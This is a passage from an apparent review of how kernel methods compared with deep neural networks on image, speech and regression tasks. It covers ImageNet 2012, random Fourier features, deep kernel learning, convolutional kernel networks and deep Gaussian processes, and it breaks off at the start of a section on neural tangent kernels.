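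On digits with random noise in the background, multilayer kernel machines with arc-cosine kernels had error rates between 6.36 and 7.52 per cent, compared with 14.58 per cent for a Gaussian SVM and 6.73 per cent for the deep belief network. On digits with patches of real images in the background, their error rates ranged from 18.43 to 29.79 per cent, compared with 22.61 per cent for the SVM and 16.31 per cent for the deep belief network. Selecting features by their relation to the labels helped only slightly with the random noise but significantly with the image patches.

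## 2012 to 2017: deep networks win on images, and rival explanations appear

### The ImageNet contest

In the 2012 ImageNet contest, teams trained programs on about 1.3 million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories. A program could name five categories for each test image, and its answer counted as an error only if all five were wrong. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton entered a network with five convolutional layers, three fully connected layers and 60 million parameters, described in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012). ImageNet (2012) reported that the network's error rate was 16.4 per cent, or 15.3 per cent with extra training images. The runner-up, a team from the University of Tokyo, had an error rate of 26.2 per cent.

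*Scalable Multiclass Object Categorization with Fisher Based Features* (Gunji, Higuchi and colleagues, 2012) describes the Tokyo system. The system computed four kinds of hand-designed descriptor, short lists of numbers that each summarise a small patch, at points on a grid across the image. SIFT records the directions of edges, CSIFT adds colour, LBP records fine texture and GIST records coarse layout. The team reduced each descriptor to 64 numbers and modelled the overall distribution of descriptors as a mixture of 256 Gaussians. For each image, they calculated how the log-probability of its descriptors would change if the mean or variance of each Gaussian changed slightly. The rescaled derivatives form the image's Fisher vector. This vector has 262,144 entries because each Gaussian has 64 means and 64 variances, and the team repeated the calculation for eight overlapping regions of the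 image.

A linear classifier for each kind of descriptor then scored the 1,000 categories, and a weighted sum combined the scores. The runner-up was therefore a fixed-kernel method, because the inner product of two Fisher vectors is a kernel that doesn't depend on the labels. The weights in the final sum did depend on the labels, but they lowered the test error by less than one percentage point compared with equal weights.

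The other leading teams used Fisher vectors too. In its slides, Oxford VGG, the Oxford computer-vision group that came third, noted that three teams' Fisher-vector entries were within 1.1 points of each other and the best was 9.8 points behind the network. The group described the approach as saturated, because more ready-made features or more dimensions no longer helped much. More dimensions had helped earlier. A joint team from Xerox and the French institute INRIA had an error rate of 33.4 per cent with 64,000 dimensions and 27.1 per cent with a million, but Oxford was already at 27.3 per cent with 270,000.

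In the contest, a network with learned features beat the best fixed kernels of its day by a wide margin, but this does not show that learning the features was the reason. The network also had convolution built in, though Fisher vectors share some of that advantage because they treat a patch the same way wherever it lies within a region. The winning team also trained on altered copies of the images. Donahue, Jia and colleagues (2013), in *DeCAF*, report that one of these alterations, random changes to the colours, had cut the error by more than one point, and that the winning entry averaged seven networks, which together had a single-guess error of 36.7 per cent, compared with 40.7 per cent for one network. None of these differences looks large enough to explain a gap of ten points, but nobody entered a version of the network with untrained lower layers.

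One entry, by another team from INRIA and Xerox, learned a representation from the labels but still did badly. It learned a linear map of 64,000-dimensional Fisher vectors, then gave each image the category whose training images lay nearest on average. Its best error rate was 34.5 per cent, slightly worse than the 33.4 per cent from linear SVMs on Fisher vectors of the same size. The comparison is rough because the final classifiers differed, but adding a learned linear layer to hand-designed descriptors brought no visible benefit. The winning network's gain from learning therefore probably came from learning the descriptors themselves.

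### Frozen features and a linear SVM

Researchers soon tried the network's features on other tasks. Donahue and colleagues trained a network of the winning design on ImageNet and froze all its weights. They fed it images from Caltech-101, an older object-recognition dataset, and recorded the outputs of the upper hidden layers. They then trained only a linear classifier on these outputs, using 30 labeled images per class. Like the last layer of any network, this classifier is a kernel method, but the Caltech labels cannot change its kernel.

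The table shows accuracy averaged over five random splits. Layer 5 is the last convolutional layer, and layers 6 and 7 are fully connected. Dropout sets a random half of the features to zero during training, which makes the classifier depend less on any one of them.

| Classifier on frozen features | Layer 5 | Layer 6 | Layer 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 63.3% | 84.3% | 84.9% |
| Linear SVM | 77.1% | 84.8% | 83.2% |
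| Logistic regression with dropout | – | 86.1% | 85.7% |
| Linear SVM with dropout | – | 86.9% | 85.5% |

On layers 6 and 7, an SVM does about as well as logistic regression, the usual last layer of a network. The choice of layer matters much more, and moving from layer 5 to layer 6 adds at least seven points. The SVM, then, was not what had held kernel methods back. Bengio and LeCun's hybrid on the NORB toys had suggested the same in 2007, but there the network and the SVM learned the same task. Here the features were learned from one set of labels and proved useful for another. Donahue and colleagues report that they also beat conventional features at distinguishing bird species and kinds of scene. A Gram matrix that only reproduced the ImageNet categories would not have transferred so well.

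The margin on Caltech-101 was small, however. The best earlier system, which combined five kinds of hand-designed feature with a classifier that used several kernels, reached 84.3 per cent. The frozen features beat it by 2.6 points with dropout and by only half a point without. The network that produced them had also been trained on over a million ImageNet photographs, which the older system did not use. A two-layer convolutional network with no ImageNet training had reached 65.5 per cent. Donahue and colleagues take its poor result as a sign that depth matters, but the difference in training data could explain it equally well.

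*CNN Features off-the-shelf* (2014) extended the test to a wider range of recognition and image-retrieval tasks. It again put simple classifiers on the frozen outputs of a network, in this case OverFeat, which had been trained for the 2013 ImageNet contest. These classifiers competed well with systems that specialists had tuned for each task, and the paper concludes that deep convolutional networks should from then on be the "primary candidate in essentially any visual recognition task".

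These experiments show that a fixed kernel can work very well on photographs if it is given features that a network has already learned. They are good evidence that the features accounted for most of the gap between deep networks and kernel methods on images. Like the NORB experiment, however, they don't separate the effect of learning those features from the effect of convolution.

### Random Fourier features

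The strongest evidence against the argument came from speech recognition, where kernel methods first had to handle far more data. The largest training set in these experiments had 16 million examples, and its full Gram matrix would fill about two petabytes. The researchers therefore used random Fourier features, a method Rahimi and Recht published in 2007, which replaces the kernel's infinite list of features with a finite random one.

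The method applies to kernels that depend only on the difference x − x', as the Gaussian kernel does. By a theorem of Bochner, any continuous kernel of this type, scaled so that k(x, x) = 1, is an average of cosine waves:

k(x, x') = E[cos(ω·(x − x'))]

where E is the average over a random vector ω. Each ω sets the direction and frequency of one wave, and the choice of kernel determines the distribution of ω. For the Gaussian kernel with bandwidth γ, the coordinates of ω are independent Gaussians with variance 2/γ². The Laplacian kernel, which uses the sum of absolute differences between coordinates in place of the squared distance, has a Cauchy distribution, in which a few coordinates of ω are usually much larger than the rest.

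To build the features, draw D random vectors ω₁, …, ω_D from that distribution and D random shifts b₁, …, b_D evenly between 0 and 2π. Feature i of an input x is

zᵢ(x) = √(2/D) cos(ωᵢ·x + bᵢ).

Multiplying the values of this feature for x and x' gives 1/D times the sum of two cosines, cos(ωᵢ·(x − x')) and cos(ωᵢ·(x + x') + 2bᵢ). The random shift bᵢ makes the second cosine average to zero. The sum of all D products therefore estimates k(x, x'). For the Gaussian kernel, the standard error of this estimate is at most 1/√D, or 0.01 with 10,000 features.

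A linear classifier trained on z(x) approximates a classifier with the original kernel. The training computation grows in proportion to nD rather than n² or n³, and the classifier can be trained on small batches without storing a Gram matrix. The model resembles a network with one hidden layer of cosine units, except that the weights ωᵢ stay at their random starting values. This makes it a convenient test of the argument, because it has the scale and training procedure of a network but its features do not depend on the labels.

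### Kernels that matched networks on speech

*How to Scale Up Kernel Methods* (Lu, May and colleagues, 2014) compared such kernels with deep networks on recorded telephone conversations in Bengali and Cantonese. Both kinds of model took 360 numbers describing a 25-millisecond slice of sound and its neighbours, and gave a probability to each of 1,000 phonetic states, each a part of a speech sound in context. IBM's speech recogniser then combined these probabilities with a model of likely word sequences to produce a transcript.

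The best kernel model used a single kernel with up to 200,000 random features. On Bengali, it got 70.0 per cent of words wrong, compared with 69.5 per cent for the team's best network and 70.4 per cent for IBM's. On Cantonese, it got 65.7 per cent of characters wrong, compared with 66.3 and 67.3 per cent for the two networks. The error rates are high because the recordings were noisy and each language had only about 20 hours of training speech. But the comparison was nearly like for like, and a fixed kernel with one bandwidth matched networks with four and five hidden layers.

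Lu and colleagues also compared kernels and networks on images. On a set of 6.75 million distorted handwritten digits, the kernel and network that did best in validation had error rates of 0.85 and 0.77 per cent, a difference of eight test digits. On CIFAR-10, with a random 10,000 training images held back for validation, the best kernel had an error rate of 42.2 per cent and the best network 43.3 per cent. They left out convolutional networks, which they knew to be much better on CIFAR-10, because neither of their models had any built-in knowledge of images. The CIFAR-10 result is some evidence against the view that deep networks won because they learn features, since a fully connected network with three hidden layers learned its features from the labels and did no better than a Gaussian kernel. Learned features may still explain why convolutional networks do well. Researchers later ran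 the complementary test on CIFAR-10, using large fixed kernels with convolution built in.

The two models scored similarly but appear to have learned different functions. When Lu and colleagues averaged the outputs of the best kernel and the best network, the error fell on every task, from 42.2 to 40.3 per cent on CIFAR-10 and from 65.7 to 64.9 per cent on Cantonese. The kernel also needed many more parameters. On Bengali, a kernel model with 10 million parameters predicted the phonetic states about as well as a network with one hidden layer of 500 units and 0.68 million weights. Lu and colleagues attribute this to using random features instead of adapting them to the data.

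The kernels did less well on Broadcast News, a standard English test with 45 hours of training speech and 5,000 phonetic states. Lu, Guo and colleagues (2016), in *A Comparison between Deep Neural Nets and Kernel Acoustic Models*, report word error rates of 18.6 per cent for the kernel and 16.6 per cent for their best network. The gap puzzled them because both models gave about the same probability to the correct phonetic state. The kernel spread the remaining probability more evenly over the wrong states, which apparently made the recogniser's later stages less accurate. Choosing models partly by how confident their predictions were lowered the error rates to 17.5 and 16.1 per cent, narrowing the gap from 2.0 to 1.4 percentage points.

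May, Garakani and colleagues (2017), in *Kernel Approximation Methods for Speech Recognition*, closed most of it with three changes.

One was a linear bottleneck of 250 units, which May and colleagues placed between the random features and the outputs. With 100,000 features and 1,000 states, it cut the number of output weights from 100 million to about 25 million and made all the states share the same 250 combinations of features. Cho and Saul had suspected that their arc-cosine SVMs lacked this kind of sharing between classes.

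They also selected random features over 50 rounds. In each round, they trained the model briefly, kept the features with the largest output weights, and replaced the rest with new draws. The number they kept rose steadily, so the final set of 100,000 came from about 2.5 million candidates. They used a score that rewards confident predictions as well as accurate ones to decide when to stop training.

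The table shows what each change added for the Laplacian kernel on the development data, which May and colleagues used to choose models. TIMIT is a small set of English sentences read aloud, scored by errors in individual speech sounds. The last column gives results for the best network, which could also use the bottleneck and the new stopping rule.

| Error rate | Fixed kernel | With bottleneck | And feature selection | And new stopping rule | Best network |
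|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 74.5% | 72.1% | 71.1% | 70.4% | 70.2% |
| Cantonese | 69.9% | 68.2% | 67.5% | 66.7% | 67.1% |
| Broadcast News | – | 17.9% | 17.1% | 16.7% | 16.4% |
| TIMIT | 20.6% | 19.2% | 18.6% | 18.4% | 18.6% |

On separate test data, the best kernel of any type and the best network were within half a point of each other on all four sets (lower is better). The kernel was ahead on Cantonese (63.2 per cent against the network's 63.7) and TIMIT (20.4 against 20.5), and the network was ahead on Bengali (69.1 against the kernel's 69.2) and Broadcast News (11.7 against 11.9).

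Two of the three changes, the bottleneck and feature selection, made the kernel depend on the labels. Training sets the weights that produce the bottleneck's outputs, which are the features that the final layer receives. Feature selection changes the distribution of the vectors ω, and therefore the kernel. It helped the Laplacian kernel most, because each Laplacian feature responds mainly to a few inputs, so keeping the useful features amounts to finding the useful inputs. The surviving features gave extra weight to inputs that speech researchers already knew to be informative. Selection helped much less with Gaussian features, which respond to all the inputs at once.

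Without any of the changes, the best kernel trailed the best network by 0.9 to 1.5 points on all three datasets where May and colleagues could compare them. The kernels caught up only after they had begun to learn a representation, so the results support the argument for learned representations more than they contradict it. However, they do not show that the representation had to be deep, since one layer of selected random features and one linear layer were enough to catch up.

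The 2014 results on Bengali and Cantonese are a better counterexample, since that kernel had neither selected features nor a bottleneck. It may have done better than May and colleagues' plain kernels because of a more careful optimiser, which works only when the training problem is convex and needs too much memory for larger tasks. Also in 2014, Lu and colleagues combined a Gaussian and a Laplacian kernel by adding, multiplying and composing them. Most of the combinations predicted the phonetic states slightly better than a single kernel did, but all of them made the transcripts worse, by 1.2 to 3.4 points.

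Two features of the set-up favoured the kernels throughout. First, the inputs had already been extensively engineered, including adjustments for each speaker, so much of the representation was in place before either model was trained. Pixels are a much harder starting point. Second, the networks were not the strongest available. May and colleagues chose fully connected networks as a solid baseline, and note that convolution, recurrent layers with memory, dropout and unsupervised pre-training could all have improved them. Slides from a talk by Fei Sha, who led the kernel project with colleagues at IBM and Columbia, list another of the team's networks at 15.5 per cent on Broadcast News, compared with 16.7 for their best kernel at the time.

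*Being Shallow and Random is (almost) as Good as Being Deep* (Sha, 2016) describes how the team built that kernel. They first trained a kernel model with a bottleneck, then froze it and trained a second kernel model on the bottleneck's outputs. With the representation learned in the first stage, the error fell from 18.6 to 16.7 per cent. Sha regarded the theoretical need for depth as a myth, at least for practical tasks, but concluded from the same experiments that the best kernel has to adapt to the data.

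All these scores are now out of date. By 2015, deep residual networks had cut the five-guess error on ImageNet to 3.6 per cent, and image systems have since moved to transformers, a later network design, and to general models that handle text and pictures together. Most speech recognisers now use one large network to turn sound into text, without a separate model for phonetic states. OpenAI's Whisper, released in 2022, was trained on 680,000 hours of audio. The kernels of 2014 to 2017 matched the networks of their time on tasks that were small even then, so their results are weak evidence of how fixed kernels would do at the present scale.

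### Did kernels lose because they were too slow?

A rival explanation is that kernel methods required too much computation to learn from millions of examples, which deep networks could do. On this account, deep networks would have won even if their features had been no better. *Optimizing Kernel Machines using Deep Learning* (Song, Thiagarajan and colleagues, 2017) lists both heavy computation and the lack of learned representations as limitations of kernel methods.

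The computation and memory that kernel methods need were a real obstacle, but they do not explain the ImageNet result well. The runner-up trained linear classifiers on explicit features, so it never computed a Gram matrix. This took about two weeks on 124 processor cores, with half the time spent extracting the features. The winning network trained for about a week on two graphics processors. Both teams used all the training images they wanted, and the network made far fewer errors. Computation and memory are hardly an issue on Caltech-101, where the training set has about 3,000 images and its Gram matrix fits in 75 megabytes. Frozen network features still beat a system with several hand-designed kernels on that dataset.

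Kernel methods were not always slower to train than deep networks. In 2014, Lu and colleagues timed both on Bengali speech data with the same graphics processor. A kernel model with 25,000 random features took up to five hours, while a network with four hidden layers took just under 17, including twelve for pre-training. The kernel model needed 100,000 features to reach its best error rate, and the team trained these as four separate blocks, for a total of about 20 hours. Tuning took much less work for the kernel model, which had two main settings to search, whereas the team thought it fairly common to choose a network from hundreds or thousands of candidates.

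More computing power soon stopped helping the kernels, which suggests that a lack of it was not what limited them. On CIFAR-10, going from 200,000 random features to four million lowered the kernel's error by only 0.6 points, or 0.9 with noise added to the training images. On Bengali, 200,000 features did no better than 100,000. The kernels were close to the best their fixed formulas allowed. Later solvers such as ASkotch reduced the computation needed to fit full kernel models, but they have not brought fixed kernels back into mainstream image or speech recognition.

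Computation did matter in another way, because graphics processors made it practical to train 60 million weights on over a million photographs. Without them, the network might have lost to Fisher vectors in 2012. This helps explain why learned features became feasible, and it is compatible with the view that they were better.

Writing from the time suggests that deep networks prevailed over kernel methods for different reasons in vision and speech. In vision, where fixed kernels and hand-designed features had led, the Oxford slides and *CNN Features off-the-shelf* both focus on accuracy. In speech, Lu and colleagues wrote in 2016 that kernel methods had seen very few successful applications and that people considered them impractical because they scaled so poorly. Poor scaling is a good explanation for why kernels never became established in large-scale speech recognition, but it doesn't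 explain well why they lost their lead on images.

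## 2007 to 2026: putting learned features inside kernels

An SVM on top of frozen network features cannot change those features. Some researchers instead built kernels with thousands or millions of parameters that could be learned from the labels. They took three main approaches: a neural network that feeds a standard kernel, layers of kernels on image patches, and a stack of Gaussian processes.

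### A network inside a kernel

Deep kernel learning applies a standard kernel k to the outputs of a neural network g:

k_deep(x, x') = k(g(x), g(x')).

The result is a valid kernel, because the features that k assigns to g(x) are also features of x. If k is Gaussian, two inputs count as similar when the network maps them to nearby points. The network's weights become hyperparameters of the kernel, and training sets them in the same way as a bandwidth, by maximising the log marginal likelihood

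log p(y) = −½ yᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹y − ½ log|K + σ²I| + constant.

The first term measures how well the model fits the labels. The second is a complexity penalty based on the determinant of K + σ²I. This penalty is large when the model treats the training points as unrelated and small when it treats them as near copies of each other.

The derivative of the log marginal likelihood with respect to the Gram matrix K is ½(ααᵀ − (K + σ²I)⁻¹), where the entries of α = (K + σ²I)⁻¹y are the coefficients of the kernel predictor. Each αᵢ equals the model's error on example i divided by σ². The ααᵀ term therefore makes two examples more similar if the model's errors on them have the same sign, and less similar if the errors have opposite signs. Backpropagation then uses these derivatives to compute the gradient with respect to the network's weights.

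*Using Deep Belief Nets to Learn Covariance Kernels for Gaussian Processes* (Salakhutdinov and Hinton, 2007) put learned features inside a kernel. The main task was to estimate the angle of a rotated face from a small greyscale image. Salakhutdinov and Hinton trained a deep belief network with three layers of 1,000 units on 12,000 images without labels, put a Gaussian kernel on its top layer, and then fine-tuned all the weights on the labelled images. The table shows the root mean square error in degrees on faces of people not in the training set.

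| Labelled images | Kernel on pixels | Kernel on features learned without labels | After fine-tuning with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 22.24 | 17.94 | 15.28 |
| 500 | 17.25 | 12.71 | 7.25 |
| 1,000 | 16.33 | 11.22 | 6.42 |

The last two columns come close to a fair test of whether adapting the kernel to the labels improves accuracy. Both use the same architecture, kernel and labelled images, without convolution, and only fine-tuning lets the labels change the features. With 1,000 labels, fine-tuning cut the error by more than 40 per cent. Giving each unsupervised feature its own length-scale, a simpler change than fine-tuning, achieved some of that gain, reducing the error from 11.22 to 8.77. Separate length-scales for the pixels made almost no difference (16.36 against 16.33).

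The benefit depended heavily on the task. When the model had to output the value of a handwritten digit as a number, fine-tuning with 1,000 labels lowered the error only from 1.07 to 1.03, compared with 1.25 for the kernel on pixels.

Salakhutdinov and Hinton's Gaussian process took time proportional to the cube of the number of labelled images. *Deep Kernel Learning* (Wilson, Salakhutdinov and colleagues, 2015) reduced this to time roughly proportional to the number of examples. Their network reduced each input to about two numbers. They then computed the kernel on a regular grid in that space and interpolated between grid points. They first trained an ordinary network, then attached the kernel and trained everything together.

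They tested the method on 16 regression datasets with between 2,565 and two million examples. With their more flexible base kernel, deep kernel learning had a lower error than a plain network of the same design on 15 datasets and tied on the other, though it apparently also had an extra stage of training. The best of several flexible kernels without a network beat the plain network on six datasets, lost on six and tied on four. Picking the best kernel for each dataset favours the kernels somewhat, but on tables of numbers, unlike images, a network's learned features gave it no general advantage over a well-chosen kernel.

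On the rotated faces, Wilson and colleagues used a convolutional network and all 12,000 labels, and got an error of 6.07 degrees. They also plotted the kernel matrix for 400 test faces sorted by angle. The largest values lay along the diagonal, so the trained kernel gave high similarity to faces at similar angles, even for people who were not in the training data. With a Gaussian kernel on the pixels, the large values were spread across the matrix.

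### Overfitting by making all points look alike

Wilson and colleagues wrote in 2015 that the marginal likelihood would automatically calibrate the model's complexity. Ober, Rasmussen and van der Wilk found in *The Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning* (2021) that it often does not when the kernel contains a whole neural network.

Their explanation starts with the output scale s, a number that multiplies the whole kernel and that nearly every Gaussian process learns. Write K + σ²I = s(K̂ + ρI), where K̂ contains the correlations between training points and ρ is the noise variance divided by s. The log marginal likelihood becomes

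log p(y) = −(1/2s) yᵀ(K̂ + ρI)⁻¹y − (n/2) log s − ½ log|K̂ + ρI| + constant.

Setting the derivative with respect to s to zero gives

s = yᵀ(K̂ + ρI)⁻¹y / n.

With this value of s, the data-fit term is exactly −n/2, whatever the network has learned. Any further improvement has to come from lowering the complexity penalty,

(n/2) log s + ½ log|K̂ + ρI|.

Ober and colleagues argue that s cannot fall much without spoiling the fit, so training mainly lowers the determinant, which it can do by making the points more correlated. For two points with correlation r and no noise, the determinant is 1 − r², which falls from 1 to 0.02 as r rises from 0 to 0.99. A kernel with one bandwidth can raise correlations only crudely, but a network can raise them between all the training points while still fitting the labels.

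Wilson, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Response to Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning*, object that s depends on the labels and on every other kernel parameter rather than being a free constant, so the term (n/2) log s still measures the fit. They add that if the argument held in general, fitting an ordinary Gaussian process would always produce enormous length-scales and nearly straight lines, which does not happen.

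The objection is correct, but it does not protect a kernel that contains a flexible network. Suppose there are n examples with distinct labels and no noise, and a Gaussian kernel compares them using a single number per example, which in an ordinary Gaussian process is the input. Dividing the length-scale by a small ε shrinks the determinant in proportion to ε^(n(n−1)). But unless the labels follow a simple curve, s has to grow like 1/ε^(2(n−1)) to keep fitting them. This growth outweighs the smaller determinant, so the penalty rises and training avoids very long length-scales.

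Now suppose the number is the output of a network that can return ε times each training label. The determinant shrinks at the same rate, but the labels are now a straight-line function of the feature, so s grows only like 1/ε². With more than three examples, the penalty falls without limit as ε shrinks. The marginal likelihood therefore increases when the network memorises the labels and maps all the points close together, and only the noise term limits this increase.

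Ober and colleagues saw this in a problem with one input and 200 examples. In five training runs, the data-fit term settled near −100, as the formula predicts. The correlations were close to 1 everywhere, and runs with weaker correlations ended with a lower marginal likelihood. The fitted curve was jagged and very inaccurate outside the range of the data. The same network trained by ordinary least squares overfitted less, and a plain Gaussian process fitted the data well.

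On five standard regression datasets, deep kernels trained on all the data at once overfitted badly, in most cases more than networks trained the same way. Training on small random batches usually gave better test predictions despite a worse score on the training objective. On a dataset of buildings' energy use, the objective per example fell from 3.01 with full batches to 1.21 with small ones. Ober and colleagues conclude that deep kernel learning had worked in practice largely because random batches add noise to training, which discourages overfitting, and not because of the marginal likelihood.

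Their image experiments used a ResNet-18 with either a linear layer or a Gaussian kernel at the end. On CIFAR-10, without altered copies of the images, the network with the linear layer classified 79 per cent of test images correctly. The deep kernel reached 63 per cent when trained from scratch and 79 per cent when it started from the trained network. With the network frozen and only the kernel trained, accuracy was 78 per cent. The kernel gave better probabilities, however. The average log-probability of the correct class was −1.13 with the kernel and −2.05 with the linear layer, so the kernel was less confident when it was wrong.

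Sampling many plausible sets of weights and averaging their predictions, instead of using one set, removed the overfitting on the one-input problem. On the task of estimating people's ages from photographs, a version that needed less computation cut the error from about 0.4 to 0.16 in standardised units. But it helped the plain network just as much, so the gain came from the averaging, not the kernel.

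In their 2025 reply, Wilson and colleagues agree that training needs care, though they report good results with full batches too. They suggest pre-training the network, sometimes freezing it afterwards, or penalising large weights. They also suggest replacing the marginal likelihood with a conditional version, which measures how well the model predicts some of the training labels given the rest. The conditional version helps most on small datasets.

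### Kernels on image patches

Convolutional kernel networks start from a kernel and arrive at something close to a convolutional network. Mairal, Koniusz and colleagues (2014), in *Convolutional Kernel Networks*, introduced them, and Mairal (2016), in *End-to-End Kernel Learning with Supervised Convolutional Kernel Networks*, revised the design so that labels could train it. The revised version compares two small image patches with the kernel

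k(x, x') = ‖x‖ ‖x'‖ exp(a(cos θ − 1)),

where θ is the angle between the patches, treated as vectors, and a sets how quickly similarity falls as the angle grows. For patches of length 1 this is a Gaussian kernel, so each patch has infinitely many features.

To make the features finite, Mairal chooses p anchor patches z₁, …, z_p and replaces the features φ(x) of each patch by the nearest combination of φ(z₁), …, φ(z_p). For patches of length 1, p numbers describe this combination:

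ψ(x) = K_Z^(−1/2) k_Z(x),

where K_Z is the Gram matrix of the anchors and k_Z(x) lists the kernel values between x and each anchor. The inner product ψ(x)·ψ(x') approximates k(x, x'), and it is exact if either patch is an anchor. This is the same idea as using inducing points to reduce the work in a large kernel problem, applied to patches instead of whole images.

In practice, the computation looks like a layer of a convolutional network. It takes inner products between the anchors and every patch in the image (a convolution), applies an exponential to each one, and multiplies the results by a fixed matrix. It then pools the features with a weighted average over neighbouring positions. The next layer repeats the process on patches of the resulting map.

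Without labels, the anchors are the cluster centres of a large sample of patches. With labels, gradient descent adjusts the anchors in every layer to reduce the classification error. The patch kernel's formula stays the same, but the kernel between whole images changes with the anchors.

| CIFAR-10 model | Do labels train the features? | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Two layers, original 2014 method | No | 21.7% |
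| The same architecture with anchor patches | No | 19.3% |
| Two very wide layers (1,024 and 16,384 anchors) | No | 14.2% |
| Nine layers of 128 anchors | Yes | 11.95% |
| Nine layers of 512 anchors | Yes | 10.2% |

The best supervised model had an error rate four points lower than the best unsupervised model, but the supervised models also had more layers, so the table does not show how much of the gain came from the labels. Its error rate of 10.2 per cent was similar to that of several convolutional networks of the time, though the best published network trained without altered images reached 7.62 per cent.

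The unsupervised results fit less well with the argument that deep networks won because they learn their features from labels. In his slides *Towards Deep Kernel Machines*, Mairal (2016) gives the 2012 network design an error of about 18 per cent on CIFAR-10. A two-layer kernel method whose features never depended on the labels had an error nearly four points lower. A Gaussian kernel on raw pixels had an error of 42.2 per cent in the 2014 experiments by Lu and colleagues, so comparing patches and pooling the results reduced the error much more than using labels did afterwards. The anchors did depend on the training images, however, so these features were still partly learned.

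On MNIST, learning features without labels helped most when labels were scarce. With 300 labelled digits, one of Mairal and colleagues' unsupervised models had an error rate of 4.15 per cent, compared with 7.18 per cent for a convolutional network. With all 60,000 labels, both had an error rate of 0.53 per cent.

### Stacks of random functions

A deep Gaussian process has no neural network in it. Damianou and Lawrence, who introduced the model in *Deep Gaussian Processes* (2013), feed the output of one Gaussian process into another:

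f(x) = f₂(f₁(x)), with f₁ and f₂ both random functions drawn from Gaussian processes.

A deep Gaussian process can have more than two layers. Each layer's kernel has a fixed formula and a few hyperparameters, but the second kernel compares values of f₁, which depend on the labels after the model is fitted to the data. A deep Gaussian process averages over all the functions f₁ that are plausible given the data, whereas a deep kernel uses a single learned function g and doesn't account for uncertainty about it. The averaging should make it harder to overfit by memorising the labels.

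That average has no exact formula. Let F be the values of f₁ at the n training inputs. If F were known, the second layer would be an ordinary Gaussian process, and the probability of the labels would have the usual closed form. Since F is unknown, the marginal likelihood is

p(y) = ∫ N(y; 0, K₂(F) + σ²I) N(F; 0, K₁) dF,

where N(·; 0, C) is a Gaussian density with mean zero and covariance C, K₁ is the Gram matrix of the inputs, and K₂(F) is the Gram matrix of the hidden values. F appears inside the kernel K₂, and then inside the inverse and the determinant of the resulting matrix. The integral runs over at least n dimensions and has no known solution, so every practical method approximates it.

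Damianou and Lawrence replaced the true distribution of the hidden values with a simpler one and maximised a lower bound on log p(y). On 150 images of digits, the bound was highest for a model with five hidden layers, which suggests that depth can be useful even with little data. But Wilson and colleagues noted in 2015 that such models needed much more computation than ordinary Gaussian processes or networks, and typically could not be used with more than a few thousand examples.

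In *Doubly Stochastic Variational Inference for Deep Gaussian Processes* (2017), Salimbeni and Deisenroth removed that limit. They gave each layer a small set of inducing points, drew random samples of the hidden values, passed them through the layers, and trained on small batches. Unlike earlier approximations, theirs did not treat the layers as independent of each other. The method worked on datasets from hundreds of examples to a billion.

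On MNIST, adding a second layer to a single-layer Gaussian process reduced the error rate from 2.52 to 1.94 per cent, and a third layer reduced it only to 1.89 per cent. All three models did worse than an ordinary SVM in 1998, which had an error rate of 1.4 per cent, partly because each layer had only 100 inducing points. Deep Gaussian processes show that a kernel method can learn a representation without a network, but in this case the approximation seems to have increased the error more than learning the representation reduced it. Deep kernel machines avoid integrating over hidden values by learning the Gram matrices directly.

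### Do these results count for kernels or for networks?

A definition of "kernel method" that includes deep kernel learning also includes every network with a linear last layer. Under that definition, one could say that kernel methods caught up with networks on images, but the label no longer distinguishes kernel methods from those networks.

In two experiments, accuracy depended more on the learned features than on the kernel. In Ober and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test, replacing the linear last layer with a Gaussian kernel left accuracy at 79 per cent. Salakhutdinov and Hinton kept the same kernel but changed the features, and the error fell from 16.33 to 6.42 degrees. The Gaussian kernel mainly improves estimates of uncertainty, and adds some accuracy on tables of numbers.

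Convolutional kernel networks are harder to classify. Mairal calls the supervised version a new type of convolutional neural network, and *Convolutional Patch Representations for Image Retrieval* (2016) interprets the unsupervised version in two ways, one of them as a type of convolutional network. The kernel determines the nonlinear function and how the features are scaled, and gradient descent or clustering determines the rest. The results of these networks show that kernels can be accurate on images when they have both convolution and features fitted to the data.

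### Where the hybrids are useful now

Deep kernels are now most useful where data are expensive and a prediction needs a reliable error bar. In their 2025 reply, Wilson and colleagues list applications including biological sequence design, materials science, health care and estimating poverty from satellite images. A deep kernel gives both a prediction and its uncertainty in one pass through its network, while averaging over many networks takes one pass through each.

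Kernels with learned features can also replace slow scientific simulations with fast approximations. In *Solving Approximation Tasks with Greedy Deep Kernel Methods*, Klink, Ehring and colleagues (2025) built kernels with up to eight layers, which alternate between linear maps and trainable one-dimensional functions made from kernels. After training the layers, they fixed the kernel and built the predictor one example at a time, always adding the training example with the largest remaining error. The final model uses only a small part of the training set, so it is fast to evaluate.

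They tested these kernels on problems including chemicals flowing through porous rock and systems of differential equations. The deep kernels were often more accurate than standard networks and graph networks and used similar or less computation. Extra layers helped on the more complex problems. As with the 16 regression datasets, few of the inputs were photographs or speech, and a kernel that could adapt to the data was competitive with a network.

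In *Function Spaces Without Kernels*, Low, Miller and colleagues (2025) train a set of neural features on many related problems, freeze them, and fit each new problem by ridge regression. Prediction time depends on the number of features, not the number of training examples. Their methods for removing unnecessary features kept the accuracy of a larger model with far fewer features on a polynomial test problem, an oscillator and the orbits of two bodies. Because the neural features stay fixed on each new problem, the standard error bounds for kernel methods apply there.

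## 2018 to 2023: infinitely wide networks as a test of the argument

Most comparisons between networks and kernel methods before 2018 changed the architecture along with the method. On the NORB toys, for instance, the network had convolutional layers and the SVM on pixels had none. Infinitely wide networks made a closer comparison possible. With the usual scaling of its weights, a network becomes a fixed-kernel method as its hidden layers grow infinitely wide, and the kernel's formula still reflects the network's depth, convolution and pooling. Researchers could test a finite network and its infinite counterpart on the same images, and only the finite one could learn features.

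### Two kernels from one network

The neural network Gaussian process (NNGP) kernel extends Neal's 1994 limit to any number of layers. The top-layer Gram matrix HHᵀ/N approaches this kernel when the weights are random and the width of every hidden layer goes to infinity. A layer-by-layer recursion like Cho and Saul's computes it. The NNGP kernel describes an infinitely wide Bayesian network and a very wide network in which gradient descent trains only the last layer.

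In practice people train all the layers, and a different kernel covers that case. Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net*, credit Jacot and colleagues with naming it the neural tangent kernel (NTK) in 2018. Suppose gradient descent takes tiny steps to reduce half the sum of squared training errors. The prediction at any input x then changes at the rate

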